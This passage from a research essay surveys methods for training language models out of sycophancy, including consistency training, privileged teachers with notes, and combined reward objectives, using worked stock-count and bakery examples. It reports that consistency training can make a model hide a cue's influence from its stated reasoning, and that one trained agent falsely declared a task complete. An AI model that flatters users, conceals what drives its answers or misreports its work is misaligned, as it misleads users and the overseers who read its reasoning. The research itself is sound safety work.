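The researchers also checked whether the models mentioned the cue when it had changed their answer. After BCT, both models mentioned it much less often, on the trained cue and on average over the others. A control trained on clean prompts alone kept mentioning it about as often as before. RMCT caused no significant drop on any of the five other cues, though gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less. Imran and colleagues call BCT's effect *obfuscation*, because the cue still influences the model but the model no longer shows it. Someone reading the model's reasoning to learn why it agreed with a user would then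 miss the reason.

Part of the drop could be an artefact of sampling only one reply per prompt. Some answers moved to the suggested option by chance, so the model had no influence to report in those cases. As training removes real influence, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining cases. But on Llama, RMCT reduced the influence of the other cues as much as BCT did without the same drop in mentions, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

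RMCT should also let the model acknowledge the user's view in a conversation, something OPCT can discourage. No one has tested whether RMCT keeps models warmer.

### Two users who hope for opposite answers

RMCT doesn't need a clean prompt as its reference. The developer can instead average the rates from several related prompts and pull each rate toward that average. Imran and colleagues describe this version but ran all their experiments with a clean prompt.

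For the bakery conversation, the developer could use the pair of users described earlier, one hoping to resign and the other hoping to be talked out of it. In an invented example, the model endorses resigning in 80% of conversations with the hopeful user and 20% with the reluctant one. The reference rate is then 50%, which gives these rewards:

| Reward for the final advice | Endorses resigning | Advises against it |
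|---|---|---|
| Hopeful user (80% endorsement) | −0.06 | +0.24 |
| Reluctant user (20% endorsement) | +0.24 | −0.06 |

Training would end with the model endorsing the plan to resign half the time for both users, which is consistent but not necessarily right. If resigning is a bad idea, the reluctant user would get worse advice than before. Across the two users, the model would recommend resigning as often as it did at the start. Using the lower of the two rates as the reference would bring both to 20%, which helps only if the plan is bad.

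The developer also has to define the behaviour as support for a fixed claim, not as agreement with the user. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), which measured how often a model agreed with users on opposite sides of a topic, shows why. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with one side 100% of the time and the other 95%. On the shape of the Earth, it agreed with the false view 0% of the time and the true view 100%. If RMCT matched these agreement rates, it would barely change the model's behaviour on cats and dogs, but would train it to accept the false view of the Earth half the time.

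Models also often take both sides in moral conflicts. ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, presents the same conflict from each person's point of view. A model fails if it absolves both people (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026). *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that this happened in 48% of cases across 11 models.

One way to get a better reference rate is to ask how often people would endorse the action. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model toward the human endorsement rate and has the model judge its replies by simulating the people on each side of a conflict. A human reference could correct a model that approves of nearly everything. But a model could endorse the correct share of plans, say 30%, and still choose the wrong ones.

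Rate matching therefore needs a second signal about whether the advice is sound. Since RMCT is already reinforcement learning, the developer can add a grader's score to its reward. Mohsin and colleagues similarly combined consistency with factual correctness for single replies. Matching two users' rates makes it harder for a biased grader to reward each user's preferred answer, but a grader that gives every risky plan a high score could still push both rates up together.

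### A teacher that sees a note

RMCT with two users gives one reward per reply or conversation. When no clean version of the conversation exists, a developer can correct individual turns with a privileged teacher. This is a copy of the model that sees helpful information withheld from the model being trained, such as a short note ("No new evidence since turn 1").

The student first talks with a simulated user. For each turn, the teacher then reads the note and the conversation so far, including the user's pressure and the student's concessions, and scores the student's reply token by token, as in OPCT. The developer deletes nothing, so the bakery owner's savings and lease stay in the conversation. The student's earlier reply questioning 408 stays too, so the teacher can favour a later reply that corrects it.

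Han and colleagues tested a similar idea on single replies. They put a safety fact in the teacher's prompt and trained the student to raise it without being told. On topics outside the training data, OPCT did better than supervised training for two of three models and matched it for the third.

A note can be too weak to offset the pressure, which is also in the teacher's context. In the earlier example, the student gave 408 a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.95, so the divergence was 0.56. If a note only raises the teacher's probability to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.10, and a student that matched the teacher perfectly would still concede a fifth of the time. Developers can check for this with little compute by sampling some of the teacher's replies before training.

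Several methods for long conversations already give the teacher a better input than the student, but they address a problem other than sycophancy. Models often do worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit than when the whole task is in one message. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), the student gets the task over several turns, the teacher gets it in one message, and the loss applies only to the final reply. *MAIGO* (2026) adds a loss on the earlier replies.

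*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) comes closer to addressing warranted updates. Two conversations are identical until the user either keeps or revises a decision, and a teacher given the resulting task as a single prompt corrects the final answer. The same design would suit the stock example, with one branch ending in 408 and the other in 432. However, users are entitled to revise their own decisions, so the model in this experiment faces no pressure that it should resist.

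### When the teacher knows too much

Experiments with agents provide strong evidence against using notes that contain the answer. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps. A larger model wrote an instruction for each hard task, such as which function to call, and the researchers compared several ways of using these instructions.

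| Average AppWorld score, from Su and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| GRPO | 10.6 | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| Matching the teacher only | 3.4 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| GRPO plus matching the teacher | 6.0 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| GRPO with credit weighted by the teacher | 12.1 | 23.8 | 19.8 |
| GRPO with the instruction in the prompt | 16.7 | 27.4 | 32.5 |

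Matching the teacher left every model worse than before training. Even at a weight of 0.01, adding the matching loss to GRPO removed much of the improvement from GRPO. Su and colleagues explain that the student can't learn what it never sees, such as the right function, and instead learns the teacher's confident manner. In one example, the trained model declared a task complete before it had computed anything.

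This suggests, though no one has tested it, that a sycophancy note should contain only what the student could have worked out from the conversation. That would allow "No new evidence since turn 1" but exclude "The bakery will fail within a year", which could teach the student to give gloomy advice with unjustified certainty. A short note may also be better than a long one. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), using a teacher that saw a complete successful example lowered the student's success on customer-service tasks from 27.2% to 22.5%.

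Even accurate information can mislead the teacher if it doesn't fit the current turn. In *When Privileged Guidance Misaligns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed a teacher one correct way to complete a text-based household task. The example raised the teacher's average log-probability for the student's useful actions by 0.017 when the student was at a point the example covered, but lowered it by 0.052 when the student had taken another route.

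They therefore trained with GRPO at every turn but used the teacher only at turns where the example applied, and also gave it a description of the current situation. On the household tasks, success was 13 to 15 points higher than with GRPO alone for all three models tested. Showing the teacher the example at every turn gained only 2 to 10 points. The difference can't be attributed to skipping turns alone, since the teacher also got a better description. Still, the experiment supports turning a teacher off where its information doesn't apply, and it shows that adding a teacher to GRPO doesn't always fail as it did in AppWorld.

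*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the student's text becomes steadily less probable under the teacher as a task goes on, and that longer training doesn't help. The teacher's guidance may therefore be least reliable in long arguments, even though it is most needed there.

### Adding a teacher to conversation rewards

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) combine conversation rewards with a privileged teacher in dialogue. They first trained a user simulator on human conversations and taught it 13 difficult habits, such as shifting its demands or refusing to clarify them. They then froze the simulator and used it to train an agent. After a conversation, a coaching model reads each of the agent's replies, along with the simulated user's next message and private reasoning, and writes a note on how to improve the reply.

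A copy of the agent that sees this note then scores the original reply. For each token, Δ is the log-probability with the note minus the log-probability without it. The loss adds a weighted likelihood term to GRPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{t,j}\mid h_t,y_{t,<j})\bigr]$$

σ is the sigmoid function, which turns Δ into a weight between 0 and 1. With β = 1 and the invented probabilities above (0.95 and 0.05 for the teacher), a reply of 408 gets a weight of 0.61 and a reply of 418 gets 0.11. The coaching term never penalises a token directly, but because probabilities add up to 1, reinforcing 408 more strongly than 418 still makes 418 less likely on average.

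Phan and colleagues tested the agents in eight environments with nine simulated users that they hadn't used in training. The mean score was 26.10 after GRPO with GPT-5.5 as the training user, 29.54 after GRPO with their own simulator and 31.09 with coaching added. Coaching raised the score with all nine users, by 0.21 to 2.57 points.

The method wasn't designed to reduce sycophancy and might increase it, because its notes draw on what the simulated user thought of a reply. To reduce sycophancy, the coach would need to judge the evidence instead of the user's satisfaction.

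Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAMTRL*, turn the teacher's probabilities into rewards. Their model reads a long document in chunks and updates a written memory after each one. The teacher is the same model with the irrelevant passages removed. Its average probability for the tokens of a memory update, rescaled to between 0 and 1, gives a score $\hat p_t$ for that turn. The reward is

$$R_t=\hat p_t\,r$$

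where *r* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over seven tests, the average score rose from 37.3 with outcome rewards alone to 39.3 for the smaller model, and from 40.2 to 43.2 for the larger one. When Wang and colleagues added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, the scores fell to 19.2 and 38.0. They suggest that adding creates two competing goals and that the rewards also differed in scale.

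In the stock dispute, multiplying the two signals would give the model no reward for a conversation that ends on 418. Suppose $\hat p_t$ is 0.9 for a firm reply and 0.1 for a concession. A model that holds out twice, concedes twice and then recovers would receive 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A model that holds out four times and then concedes would receive zero on every turn, so its four firm replies would get no more reward than its concession.

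### A combined objective

Put together, these parts suggest a training objective for sycophancy. It rewards good conversations and penalises replies that differ from those of a teacher with a suitable note:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Bigl[R(\tau)-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}w_t\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t,n_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

*R* is the grader's score for the conversation, $n_t$ is the note at turn *t*, and λ sets how much the teacher counts. The weight $w_t$ is 0 at turns where the user brings new evidence and 1 at all others. This objective is inferred from the experiments above, and no published study appears to have tested it against sycophancy. The closest tested method is Liu and colleagues', which uses GRPO at every turn and gives the teacher a weight of 0 or 1.

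At the second turn of the stock example, the user insists without giving new evidence. The weight is 1, the note is "No new evidence since turn 1", and the teacher favours 408. At the third turn, the user reports an eighteenth box. The weight drops to 0 so that a teacher with an outdated note can't train the model to return to 408, and the reward for 432 has to come from the grader's score. At the fourth turn, the user only repeats 418. The weight returns to 1, and the note becomes "There have been 18 boxes since turn 3. No new evidence since then."

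With simulated users, the developer can take the weights and notes from the script, because the script determines when evidence arrives. If the simulator improvises an argument, a second model has to decide whether it counts as evidence. A weight of 0 also removes the teacher's help when a user mixes new facts with pressure, as in "there were 18 boxes, and it's still 418". If the developer trusts an updated note, it could be better to keep the weight at 1 for that turn.

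The developer can treat the divergence as an ordinary loss at each turn, with the history fixed. Alternatively, the developer can use the log-probability differences as negative rewards for each turn and sum them from that turn onward. The second option also discourages replies that make later concessions more likely, but its updates are noisier.

### The bakery conversation under both signals

When the bakery owner describes her market stall, savings and lease, her messages contain new evidence, so the teacher's weight is 0 and only the conversation's score can discourage the early praise. The teacher can discourage further praise in turns where she only repeats how excited she is.

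In the tenth turn, she writes that she will resign on Friday. This is new information but not evidence that the bakery will succeed, so the weight is 1. The note could read: "She gives no new facts about demand or money. A busy weekend stall is weak evidence of weekday trade. Her savings cover eight months. She can leave the lease after six." Everything in the note comes from the conversation. The teacher still sees her hopes and can respond to them kindly.

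A simple calculation shows how the teacher and the grader interact at this turn. If training on the final reply reaches its ideal end point, the result has the same form as in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of RLHF, with the teacher in place of the original model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid h_t)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid h_t,n_t)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

In this invented example, the sound advice is to wait, but the untrained model endorses resigning on Friday 70% of the time. A good note lowers the teacher's endorsement rate to 20%. A wrong note, such as "Weekend sales prove that demand is strong all week", raises it to 80%. A sound grader scores the advice to wait 0.1 higher than an endorsement, and a sycophantic grader scores it 0.1 lower.

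| Replies that endorse resigning after training (%) | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Good note, sound grader | 13 | 3 |
| Good note, sycophantic grader | 29 | 65 |
| Wrong note, sound grader | 71 | 35 |
| Wrong note, sycophantic grader | 87 | 97 |

The larger λ is, the more the result depends on the note and the less on the grader. When λ is large, a good note largely makes up for a sycophantic grader, but a wrong note overrides a sound grader. If both are wrong, training makes the model more sycophantic whatever the value of λ.

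That last case is quite likely if the same model writes the notes and grades the conversations. A model that takes a sold-out stall as proof of demand would write the wrong note and then reward the reply that follows it. The teacher adds little protection unless its errors differ from the grader's. Notes written from the scenario's facts, before anyone sees the conversation, would be less influenced by the user's enthusiasm. The developer could also hand-check a sample of conversations where the note and the grader agree, since disagreements would reveal only the errors they don't share.

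The signals can conflict even when both are reasonable. In an earlier example, asking "How did you get 418?" raised the average score from 0.7 to 0.9 because some users had found another box. A teacher whose note reads only "No new evidence" has little reason to ask. If it gives the question a probability of 1%, then under the same formula, applied to this turn alone, the model asks 3% of the time with λ = 0.2 and 36% with λ = 0.05. A better note would add that the user hasn't explained where 418 came from.

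### Training in sequence or jointly

A developer could also apply the signals one after the other, for example with consistency training first. If a model never takes back a concession, BCT can teach it to, and conversation rewards can then refine when and how it does so. A sycophantic grader could undo the first stage, but computing the KL penalty against the consistency-trained model instead of the original would slow this.

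In the reverse order, the consistency stage could remove useful habits the model learned from whole conversations, such as asking how the user got 418. Joint training applies both corrections throughout, so the teacher can respond to new ways of yielding as they appear. But it needs notes for every new conversation, and the developer has to balance two signals with different scales.

Whether the teacher changes also matters in joint training. Phan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use the current model as the teacher, whereas Han and colleagues keep the original one frozen. A current teacher keeps up with the student's abilities, but if a biased grader makes the student more sycophantic, the teacher becomes more sycophantic too. The objective above uses the frozen teacher π₀ to avoid this.

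Su and colleagues' most successful method combines notes and rewards differently. When most attempts at a task fail, the model tries again with the instruction in its prompt. Training then uses only the reward and keeps the instruction in the prompt, so the student doesn't have to imitate a better-informed teacher. For sycophancy, a note could prompt the first retractions, which the grader could then reward.

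It is doubtful that the model would still retract without the note. In 78% of successful attempts at tasks the base model couldn't solve, the instruction strongly influenced just one turn. Su and colleagues found that almost all the benefit that carried over came from the other turns. In a dispute over 418, the retraction is probably the turn that depends on the note, so it may carry over least.

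They also provide limited evidence about the order of training. When they first fine-tuned the model on successful examples, reinforcement learning with instructions did no better than plain GRPO. If the same holds for sycophancy, a short round of consistency training could make notes unnecessary in the later stage. But these tasks had checkable outcomes and no user pressing for a wrong one. For sycophancy, no published experiment appears to have compared the two orders with each other or with joint training.
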